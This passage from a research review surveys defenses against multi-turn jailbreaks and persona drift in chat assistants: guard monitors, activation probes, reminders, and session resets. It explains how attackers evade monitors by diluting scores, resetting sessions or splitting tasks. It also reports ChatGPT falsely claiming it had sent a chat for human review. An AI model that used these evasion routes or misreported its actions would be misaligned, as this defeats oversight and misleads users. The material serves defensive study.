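Pattern risk covers signs such as a sudden change of subject. The system warns at a score of 1.65 and blocks at 2.475. In the one conversation that Kulkarni and Namer work through, the first exchange has a risk of 4 and scores 2.12, so the system issues a warning. The second has a risk of 5 and scores 3.256, so the system blocks it. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 reproduce both scores exactly. With those weights, the second exchange would have scored 2.62 without any history, so the system would have blocked it anyway. The example therefore doesn't show that remembering the first exchange helped. Kulkarni and Namer give no overall detection rate or false-positive rate, and they report that setting the weights or thresholds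 wrong by 10% to 15% can cause too many false alarms or missed attacks.

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that puts up to four separate questions to an 8-billion-parameter model at each turn. An intent gate checks what the request would actually accomplish, a context gate looks for claims of authority meant to unlock an answer, a consistency gate checks the whole conversation for escalation, and an output gate checks the drafted reply. Any one gate can block on its own, and the system doesn't calculate a combined score.

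The table gives the share of attacks that obtained at least one harmful reply, with 50 attacks in each row.

| Attacks | No defense | All four gates | Without consistency gate | Without output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| SafeMTData | 30% | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| Written by people | 74% | 14% | 16% | 32% |

The output gate prevented most of the harm that the other gates missed. Only the consistency gate was designed to find escalation before the assistant replies. It blocked many attempts early, but removing it let through at most one more successful attack per row. Without it, the system blocked 72% of Crescendo attacks instead of 100%, though the other 28% obtained nothing harmful.

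The system refused 8% of harmless single prompts chosen to look dangerous. Guida and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in harmless conversations of several turns, where they could accumulate because any gate can block a turn. If each of four gates wrongly blocked 0.5% of turns, independently of the others, about 18% of ten-turn conversations would be wrongly blocked at least once. The true figure would be lower because one model answers all four questions, so the errors would overlap.

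### Is averaging insufficient by construction?

Guida and colleagues avoid scores partly because they think averaging hides attacks. They cite Corll's proof about weighted averages to show that an average of per-turn risks is "insufficient by construction." Corll is right that an average can never reach a threshold that no single turn reaches.

Corll also claims that a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, which doesn't follow. The formula gives four turns the weights 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, which add up to 6. If every turn has a risk of 0.5, the weighted average is 0.5. If the last turn has a risk of 0.5 and the others have none, it is (2 × 0.5)/6 ≈ 0.17. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the two, so part of the problem is that Corll's threshold, 0.7, is too high for an average.

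But a lower threshold doesn't solve dilution. If an attacker chats harmlessly for 16 turns and then sends four messages with a risk of 0.5, the same formula gives an average of 0.13. That is lower than the score for a single odd message in a four-turn conversation, so no threshold can catch this attack without also flagging the odd message.

The objection applies to only some of these systems. With the weights inferred above, Kulkarni and Namer's score behaves like an average that favors recent turns. If every exchange had a risk of 3 and a pattern risk of 0.6, the score would level off at about 2.31, and the system would keep warning but never block. THRD adds the history to the current rating, so its total can exceed the rating of any single message. Blocking whenever any gate flags a problem is not enough by itself, because gates that saw only harmless-looking messages would flag nothing.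 The Cognitive Firewall avoids this because its consistency gate reads the whole conversation.

Guida and colleagues report that their gates beat both THRD and Temporal Context Awareness, but they tested their own simplified versions of both. Their version of THRD left out the check on the assistant's replies. In Ma and colleagues' test, removing that check raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 17.1%. Guida and colleagues also didn't try averaging the verdicts of their four gates, which would have been the most direct test of their argument.

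## Do warning signs inside the model survive a long conversation?

SpecGuard and the other monitors in the previous section judge the text of a conversation. A monitor can also examine the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If activations differ between harmless and harmful requests, a small classifier can learn to tell them apart and raise an alarm before the assistant writes anything. SafeDream and the probes at Anthropic and Google work this way. Other monitors use gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of a particular reply.

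Both methods require access to the model's weights (its parameters), or at least help from the company that runs it, because an API returns only text. A shop without that access could run the transcript through an open model and read that model's activations instead, but the shop's own assistant might react differently.

### Stretching a single-prompt detector over a conversation

GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, places the word "Sure" after a prompt and calculates the gradient for that opening. A safety-trained model is unlikely to answer a harmful request this way, and the parameter changes that would make it do so are similar from one harmful request to the next. GradSafe averages them over a set of known harmful prompts to get a reference direction, g_unsafe. It then scores a new prompt *x* by how closely its own gradient, g(x), matches that direction:

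S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe).

The score is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to windows of consecutive user messages. They joined the messages in each window into one text and used the highest window score as the conversation's score. They tested this on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, 149 successful Crescendo attacks generated by software, and, as the harmless group, 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

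| User messages per window | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector performed worse when given the conversation history. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the human attacks when scoring one message at a time and 32% when scoring the whole history at once. The gap was wider in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history.

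Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Suppose a harmful message has the gradient (1, 0), exactly in the reference direction, and a harmless one has (0, 2). If joining the messages added their gradients, the result would be (1, 2), and the score would fall from 1 to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Real gradients don't add this exactly. Dilution also doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where the full history did best, though only slightly better than guessing. Subtracting the effect of the surrounding context, which should help if dilution is the problem, lowered the AUROC.

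GradSafe failed more seriously on Crescendo attacks. With three-message windows, an ordinary WildChat conversation outscored a successful attack about 69% of the time. The attacker's messages were formal and neutral, and the harmful content usually appeared first in the assistant's replies, which GradSafe didn't receive. The study is therefore limited evidence about long conversations. GradSafe processed the user's messages as one prompt, so the model never reacted to its own earlier concessions, which are a large part of how erosion works.

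The detector also had a severe false-alarm problem. Using three-message windows, it achieved an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations generated by Gemini, and the best threshold flagged 8.7% of those conversations. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. Some of these contained jailbreak attempts that the researchers had left in, but probably too few to explain most of the alarms. Mishra and colleagues' monitor had much the same problem, flagging every ordinary chat in a public collection.

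### Combining several layers

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, describes Sentinel, a detector that reads the activations at the last token of the input. Attention lets that token draw on everything before it, so its activations can reflect a whole conversation. When Liu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead, the signal became weaker.

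The Sentinel researchers trained a small classifier for each layer on 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a misleading introduction made the classifiers for the deeper layers miss a harmful request, but not those for the early layers. Misleading text at the end mostly affected the middle layers. Sentinel therefore combines a few layers that respond differently.

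With Qwen2.5-7B, Sentinel averaged 90.5% accuracy on four collections of single prompts, compared with 64.7% when the same model judged the prompts in words. Liu and colleagues call this a recognition–enforcement gap, because a harmful request can be detected from the activations even when the model goes on to comply. They acknowledge that a classifier can learn features that accompany harm but have no effect on the model's behavior. Three of the four collections also contain explicit or violent material like that in the training set, which makes the test easier.

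Sentinel also outperformed Llama Guard 3 in a test that mixed harmless conversations with jailbreaks spread over several turns. This is encouraging because Sentinel's training data contained no conversations. But the task was to label each input safe or unsafe, so the test didn't measure how early in an attack the signal appears. GradSafe's performance dropped sharply on WildChat, which is also a good reason to repeat the test on real chat logs.

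### How far a model moves from its usual character

GradSafe and Sentinel look for harmful requests, but unforced drift can happen without them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions both as the ordinary assistant and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction, *v*, the Assistant Axis. A model's position on the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, where *h* is its current list of activations. A lower value means that the model is further from its usual character.

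Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual position when they helped with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. They also moved away from it when asked to write in a particular literary voice.

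The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, though that message is itself shaped by the earlier conversation. If they are right, a practical request might bring a drifting model most of the way back.

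Models that have moved further from their usual assistant character are more likely to give harmful answers. When the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave a harmful answer. The correlation between distance and harmful answers was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), partly because the character the model has moved toward also matters. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

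### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to change the model's behavior, with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of *v* to move the model back to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. The formula was applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

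With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. Overall performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of them succeeding.

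The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these tests, so the trade-off could look worse on new ones. None of the four ability tests measures fiction or role-play, where a cap on leaving the assistant character seems most likely to do damage. The jailbreaks were also single prompts, so the evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, Llama gradually drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

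Capping would probably do little for the shop. "Generous," "patient" and "supportive" are among the traits closest to Llama's usual assistant character, so a model that makes an exception for a customer just out of the hospital may not have moved away from that character at all.

### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, go further in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) and try to predict when a model will switch from acceptable to unacceptable content. They published a first version of this work in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). The journal *Patterns* published the 2026 paper on October 8, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

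The formula uses three averages of activations from a late layer. **B** comes from six examples of acceptable content, such as "The Earth is round," **D** from six examples of unacceptable content, such as "The Earth is flat," and **C** from the conversation so far. The dot product of two lists, such as C·D, is larger when they point more strongly in the same direction. If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts unacceptable content at the start of the next reply. Otherwise the reply starts acceptably, but it can still tip if B·D is greater than B·B, meaning that acceptable content itself pulls the model toward unacceptable content. The number of acceptable sentences or phrases before that happens is approximately

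n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B)),

rounded up. Suppose C·B is 0.5, C·D is 0.2, B·B is 0.6 and B·D is 0.7. Then n* = (−0.3 / −0.1) × exp(−0.1) ≈ 2.7, so the reply tips after three acceptable sentences. If the user steers the conversation until C·D is 0.4, n* falls to 0.9 and the reply tips after one. Recalculating the formula at every turn would give a running warning.

Johnson and Huo tested the forecast on seven models: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, three Pythia models from EleutherAI, and two OPT models from Meta. The models range from 124 million to 12 billion parameters, and none is a current assistant. They asked each model three questions, about a flat Earth, the dangers of vaccines and whether hurting people is fun. The forecast was right in 19 of the 21 cases, or 18 of 19 if two borderline cases are excluded.

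The formula only had to predict whether unacceptable content would come immediately or later, which is much easier than predicting the exact sentence. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), an earlier version with the six smaller models, reports that always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13 of 18 cases. The formula was right in 16, only three more.

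Johnson and Huo's evidence from long conversations doesn't test the formula's use of activations. They used labels for the content of each message to analyze 207,443 replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A reply was more likely to be undesirable if the user's last message was undesirable, or if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been. Conversation length made no clear difference. This suggests that the accumulated content matters more than the number of turns, but a monitor could detect that content from the text alone. For commercial chatbots, whose activations they couldn't read, they compared the formula's general predictions with published reports of harmful replies.

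The formula is known to handle negation poorly. It can fail to distinguish "The Earth is not flat" from "The Earth is flat," which share most of their words. A shop's assistant constantly writes sentences like "I can't refund this purchase," which would break a rule if "can't" were "can."

### Do internal signals add anything to the text?

The model computes its activations from the conversation, so they contain no facts about the customer that the full transcript lacks. But they can show how this particular assistant is responding to those facts, which has to be inferred when using a separate guard model. Sentinel's advantage over the same model's written judgment is some evidence that this matters. A more practical argument for monitoring activations is that probes can take little compute, as those at Anthropic and Google do. Access to activations also allows capping, which changes the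 reply while the model is writing it, and a text monitor cannot do that.

We don't yet know whether internal signals catch gradual attacks that a good reader of the whole transcript would miss. Sheta and colleagues compared GradSafe with Llama Guard 3, but they gave Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages, and its AUROC on the human attacks was only 0.45. Qwen3Guard did far better in a separate test by Mishra and colleagues, where it received full transcripts.

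Internal monitors are also harder to maintain. When Sheta and colleagues took a threshold chosen for Llama and applied it to Qwen, the monitor flagged between 39% and 83% of harmless conversations, depending on the window. An operator would have to recalibrate such a monitor whenever the assistant's model changed, but could keep using a guard model that reads text.

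## Does repeating the rules during a conversation stop the drift?

An operator can also try to prevent drift without looking for it, by reminding the assistant of its rules during the conversation. In the simplest form of this re-grounding, software inserts the system prompt again every few turns. Alternatively, the software can insert it only when a monitor reports a problem. An operator with access to the model's weights can increase the model's attention to the original system prompt without repeating any text.

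Reminders slowed drift in most published tests, but they seldom stopped it. They also don't detect drift. Scheduled reminders go into every conversation, so the operator doesn't learn from them whether the assistant had started to drift or the user was trying to cause it.

### Drift within eight turns

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight turns, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. For example, the assistant's prompt might tell it always to reply in French, and the user's might tell it to be very happy. The researchers then went back to each turn, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the assistant answer again.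 A short program scored each answer, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French.

Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between models given random pairs of these prompts. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly within eight turns. The assistant also began to follow the other model's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the messages.

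Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the system prompt less attention when predicting each next token. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one, and the share would shrink slightly with every token. In Llama 2 7B, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The researchers attribute this pattern to the model's own words resembling the text it is continuing, while the user's words bring in something new.

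They acknowledge that this attention decay is still a hypothesis. The measurements they show come from a single attention head, one of the many parts of a model that compare tokens, in a smaller model than the ones in the drift test.

### Giving the system prompt more attention

The proposed remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where *k* is between 0 and 1 (a *k* of 1 changes nothing). It scales down the attention on everything else so that the total stays at 100%. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%. The system prompt therefore gets the biggest relative boost when it has lost the most attention.

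Split-softmax needs no training, but it makes the model worse at other things. To measure this, Li, Liu and colleagues put questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into the middle of conversations. The more strongly they applied split-softmax, the more accuracy the model lost. Repeating the system prompt also lowered accuracy, and it took up space in the conversation. At equal losses of accuracy, split-softmax kept the assistant at least as close to its instructions on average as repetition did. Split-softmax did better in the early turns and repetition did better in the later ones.

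They also tried classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. It worked very well in the first turn but not in longer conversations. The whole comparison used only one model and twenty combinations of five system prompts. The success of split-softmax also doesn't prove that lost attention causes drift, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction regardless of what weakened it.

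### Does drift keep growing?

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models from Google and Meta still followed an instruction in their last reply, in conversations of up to 50 turns. The first message gave the instruction, such as to use bullet points or never to use a certain word, and trivia questions or everyday dialogue filled the rest of the conversation. The models generally complied less as the conversations grew longer. Even the 50-turn conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens, so the instruction still fit in the models' context windows.

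The researchers also edited the earlier replies. The last reply was more likely to follow the instruction when all the earlier ones did, and much less likely when all of them broke it. This effect was stronger in longer conversations. The result supports the explanation given earlier for why one concession leads to the next. It also suggests that a reminder works best before the first violation, because it restates the rule but leaves the assistant's earlier violations in the conversation. Clearing the history would remove them, but it would also remove everything else. Robinette and colleagues tried six remedies, including repeating the instruction, and improved compliance by up to 79%.

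Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They compared models with GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for an assistant that keeps to its goal. At each turn *t*, they calculated D_t, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for the next token differ from GPT-4.1's. They then fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t.

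If *b* is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and its expected change is zero at D\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so D\* was 20.4. The paper reports a negative *b* for every model and concludes that drift settles around a fixed level.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise alone produces a negative *b*. An unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one, even if the divergence is slowly rising. Most estimates of *b* were close to −1, as expected if the divergence fluctuates around a constant average. The results are therefore consistent with drift that levels off almost immediately, but conversations of eight to ten turns are too short to rule out slow growth.

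Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders lower D*. It fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The 17.6 figure is also doubtful because, with reminders, the 8B model's *b* was −2.44. That implies that any departure from D* would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the model would never settle there.

Their simpler averages are more convincing. In simulated retail and airline conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. They also raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fit the goal by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. But the tested models played the customers, so we can learn little from these figures about whether a shop's assistant would keep to its refund rule.

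### When to remind and what to say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) is the most useful comparison of reminders and includes much newer models. The team told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. Researchers use such simulated students to test teaching software, and they are worthless for this if they gradually turn into focused, well-organized assistants.

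Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 turns. Every two turns, the same four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. Scheduled reminders came after turns 4, 8 and 12. Triggered reminders could come after any rating from turn 4 to turn 12, but only if the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its value at turn 2. The software removed each reminder from the conversation after the next reply.

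The reminder was either the full description of the student or a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona. In another version, a second model compared the latest ratings with those from turn 2 and wrote a few sentences about which behaviors to correct.

| Reminder | Score at turn 2 | Score at turn 14 | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
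| Short, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the persona had largely disappeared by turn 14, and the score was still falling. Newer models therefore drift too, and the drift doesn't always level off as early as Dongre and colleagues suggest. A possible reason for the difference, according to Leins and colleagues, is that each request in a customer service conversation brings the task up again, while a friend asking about homework never mentions the student's assigned symptoms. This fits the Assistant Axis finding that models stay near their usual character when helping with code but not in more personal conversations.

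Waiting for a trigger before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also typically took more reminders, with four full descriptions or five short reminders per conversation, compared with three on the schedule. A more tolerant threshold would have triggered fewer, but the model would have drifted further before each one.

Restating the full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder. The difference was statistically significant across all conversations, but not when Leins and colleagues analyzed the strong and moderate versions of the persona separately.

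The effect of a scheduled reminder wore off quickly. The score stayed roughly level from one rating to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by about 5 points if none did. The 5-point figure is somewhat inflated because it includes the steep drop at the start, before any reminders. Giving five scheduled reminders instead of three changed the total decline only slightly.

The specific corrections did by far the best, but the test favored them. The model that wrote them could see ratings on the same 18 symptoms used for the final score, so it could coach the student on what the judges were rating. Leins and colleagues also didn't test specific corrections on a fixed schedule. The 87% covers only the period after turn 4. The score still fell by almost 8 points overall, mostly before the first correction, so starting corrections earlier might have helped.

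In the refund case, a general reminder would repeat the 30-day rule. A specific reminder, sent after turn 5, would state that the assistant had just mentioned exceptions that don't exist and should correct this in its next reply. Writing the specific reminder requires a monitor that can identify the mistake, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation along with the shop's rules. A monitor that only produces a risk score couldn't provide the wording.

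### Applying an instruction at every token

*DIAL* (2026), published in October, describes a small add-on network that adjusts a model's activations at every token so that it follows a given instruction more or less strongly. The researchers trained the network to imitate classifier-free guidance without having to run the model twice. The probability of each possible next token is proportional to

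(probability without the instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with the instruction)^α.

At α = 1, the model behaves as if the instruction were in its prompt, and at α = 2 the instruction has a stronger effect. For a token with a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.2 with it, α = 2 gives 0.1⁻¹ × 0.2² = 0.4, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B to include a particular concept in its replies and continued each conversation for ten turns. Two other models scored how clearly the concept came through, from 0 to 2. The overall score also reflected whether the reply was fluent and did what the user asked.

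| How the model received the instruction | Concept score at turn 10 | Overall score at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In the first message only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Through DIAL only | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| In every message | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| In every message and through DIAL | 1.62 | 1.47 |

When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the concept had almost vanished by turn 10, with a score close to the 0.16 of a model given no instruction. Most of the loss came between turns 1 and 2, when the score fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Some of this may not be drift, because the model could reasonably have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. A rule in a system prompt is less ambiguous about which requests it covers.

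DIAL on its own also weakened over the conversation, probably because it was trained on single exchanges. The researchers therefore trained another version on examples half of which began with one to four unrelated earlier turns. Its overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, about as high as with the instruction in every message. But training on longer conversations was not enough alone. A different add-on that got the same training but received the instruction only before its first reply scored 0.12 at turn 10.

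For most operators, repeating the instruction is the more practical choice, because it achieved nearly the same result without requiring access to the model's weights. However, if a shop repeats a 1,000-token system prompt in each of 20 turns and keeps every copy in the history, the conversation grows by 20,000 tokens. Removing each reminder after the reply, as Leins and colleagues did, limits the addition to 1,000 tokens at a time.

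### Reminders that companies add

According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Claude website and apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but updates to it don't apply to the API. A shop that builds its assistant on the API therefore shouldn't count on those instructions and may want to write its own reminders.

Users have also described a "long conversation reminder" in Claude. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI companion, describes it as an instruction silently added to the user's message when the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. This is an outsider's account, so the trigger is uncertain. Copies of the reminder that users posted online contain instructions to protect people's wellbeing, leave out flattery and generally avoid emojis.

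Instructions like these could explain complaints about sudden changes of tone. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, feelthebern writes that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborative partner into a "hostile critic" and that users can watch it happen. This is one user's opinion, and we don't know how many others have had the same experience.

Still, a late reminder will probably make the assistant's behavior change somewhat abruptly. If an assistant has become steadily more familiar over forty turns, users will notice when it returns to its original manner in one reply. The change will also be sudden if the reminder introduces rules the assistant wasn't following before. Early and regular reminders should leave less to correct at once, although Leins and colleagues didn't measure how natural their conversations felt. In the refund case, a customer who hears at turn 5 that exceptions are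 possible and gets a flat refusal at turn 6 has good reason to be annoyed. The reminder could include an instruction to admit the mistake and apologize.

### Reminders against a deliberate attack

These studies tested repeated reminders against unforced drift or mild pressure to break a rule. In one test by Dongre and colleagues, for example, the user asks for an increasingly conversational style although the rules require a formal one. None of the studies tested reminders against an attacker who adapts to the assistant's refusals.

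Reminders that work against drift might not work against an attacker. The simulated student's symptoms probably faded because nothing in the conversation brought them up again, and a reminder can fix that. An attacker keeps supplying new reasons to break the rule, and could respond to a reminder by arguing that this case is different. Reminders also do little against an attacker who collects answers that each comply with the rules. Li, Liu and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit an assistant's tendency to adopt the instructions behind the other speaker's messages.

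Some related evidence suggests that reminders can help. Leins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues in which reminders made ChatGPT more resistant to jailbreaks. Kuo and colleagues' moderator adds warnings that work somewhat like triggered reminders. These warnings helped much more against Crescendo than against X-Teaming, which revises its approach as it goes.

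## What do session resets and length limits achieve?

Unlike a reminder, a session reset removes the assistant's earlier mistakes from the conversation, because the next reply depends only on the system prompt and the user's latest message. In the notation used earlier, the assistant's eighth reply in the refund case becomes a draw from

P(r₈ | s, u₈).

Suppose the shop cleared the conversation after turn 7. In the next message, the customer says that this sounds fair and asks the assistant to go ahead. The assistant would no longer have the messages this refers to, so it would have to ask what the customer wanted. The only statement about exceptions in its context would be the operator's.

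But the customer still remembers everything, including that mentioning a hospital stay led to talk of exceptions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists other places where information outlasts a session, such as the assistant's saved memory, files and database entries. If the assistant had saved a note that this customer qualifies for an exception, it would repeat its mistake in the next session. A user can also continue from another account.

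A reset also removes earlier refusals, which make further refusals more likely. If the monitor stores a running score with the session, the reset returns that score to zero. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came at turn 5, so with a limit of four turns, a user could repeat the first four turns in session after session without triggering it.

### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft imposed a hard limit on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, shortly after releasing a preview. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. Microsoft thought this happened partly because very long sessions can confuse the model.

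Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced limits of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic with the context cleared. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Users still asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By June, the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. In October 2023, OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* reported that some users wanted 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers.

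At each of these stages, the daily limit allowed a persistent user ten full sessions, each with a fresh start. Five turns are also enough for some attacks, reportedly including those Cisco's researchers used to get information about biological weapons. We can't tell from Bing's history how much the limit itself helped, because Microsoft was also working on other ways to make longer chats safe.

### Suggestions and forced endings

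A milder approach is to suggest a new chat and let the user decide. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recommends that companies do this more often, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025). OpenAI says it already does this, and that its guardrails are less effective in longer conversations.

Adler's advice in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) comes from studying more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and one user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Besides new chats and better use of safety classifiers, Adler recommends adequate support staff and chatbots that are honest about their abilities. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no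 way of doing. A shop's AI assistant could mislead a customer in the same way at the end of a session by promising that a colleague will have all the details.

Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini had not been part of the earlier conversation, which fits the idea that a fresh start helps. But it was also a different model, so we can't tell from this case whether a reset alone would have helped.

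Since August 2025, ChatGPT has also shown reminders to take a break during long sessions (9to5Mac, 2025). A break by itself removes nothing from the context, so if the user returns to the same chat an hour later, the model continues from the same text.

The operator can also end a conversation without asking. Banasiak (2026), in *ChatGPT z nowymi ograniczeniami. Wszystko dla naszego dobra*, reported on November 2 that OpenAI had announced automatic ending of conversations, account blocks and further limits for teenagers. For a shop, a reset triggered by an alarm would usually interrupt fewer honest customers than a fixed limit. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 harmless conversations run past five turns. A five-turn limit interrupts all 2,000, but a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate interrupts about 500. But such a reset happens only if the monitor detects the problem, while a fixed limit needs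 no monitor.

### Carrying a summary into the new session

After a full reset, the customer has to repeat the order number and delivery date and explain the whole problem again. In the refund case, this includes talking about a hospital stay a second time. If the reset comes just after the assistant has mentioned exceptions, the customer may also suspect that the shop is trying to avoid honoring its offer.

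A summary, *m*, can spare the customer most of this. The next reply is then a draw from P(r₈ | s, m, u₈), so its quality depends on what the summary includes. A good summary would list the order, the delivery date, the request and the refusal in turn 1. If it instead included the claim that the customer qualifies for an exception, it would be worse than the original transcript, because the assistant's mistake would look like an established fact, with no record of how it came about. An assistant that has already drifted is likely to include that claim, so it would be safer to use a form with fixed fields or a separate model that has been given the shop's rules.

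Leaving the mistake out of the summary is also unfair to an honest customer. The summary should record that the assistant wrongly suggested an exception, so that the assistant can correct itself and apologize.

Summaries can also lose important details. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story written with Claude models over more than six thousand messages. The app replaced older parts of the chat with a summary at least six times. After one of these, Claude Opus 5.5 could not recall what had happened a few scenes earlier and guessed one event wrong, so EshAlora had to retell the important events. This is one user's account of an extremely long chat, and a shop's conversations should be much easier to summarize.

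Other evidence that a fresh start would restore the rules is indirect. Given the results of Robinette and colleagues, removing replies that broke an instruction should help. A restart with correct records might also recover the accuracy that Şenol's models lost. But if Johnson and Huo are right that a conversation's content matters more than its length, a fixed turn limit interrupts many conversations unnecessarily.

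None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial of resets as a defense. Such a trial would run the same conversations with no reset, a full reset, and a reset that carries over a summary, then compare how often the assistant broke its rules and how often it completed the task.

### Attackers who start over on purpose

Some attackers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, request each part in a new session and combine the results themselves. Session resets and length limits don't stop them, because they don't need a long conversation.

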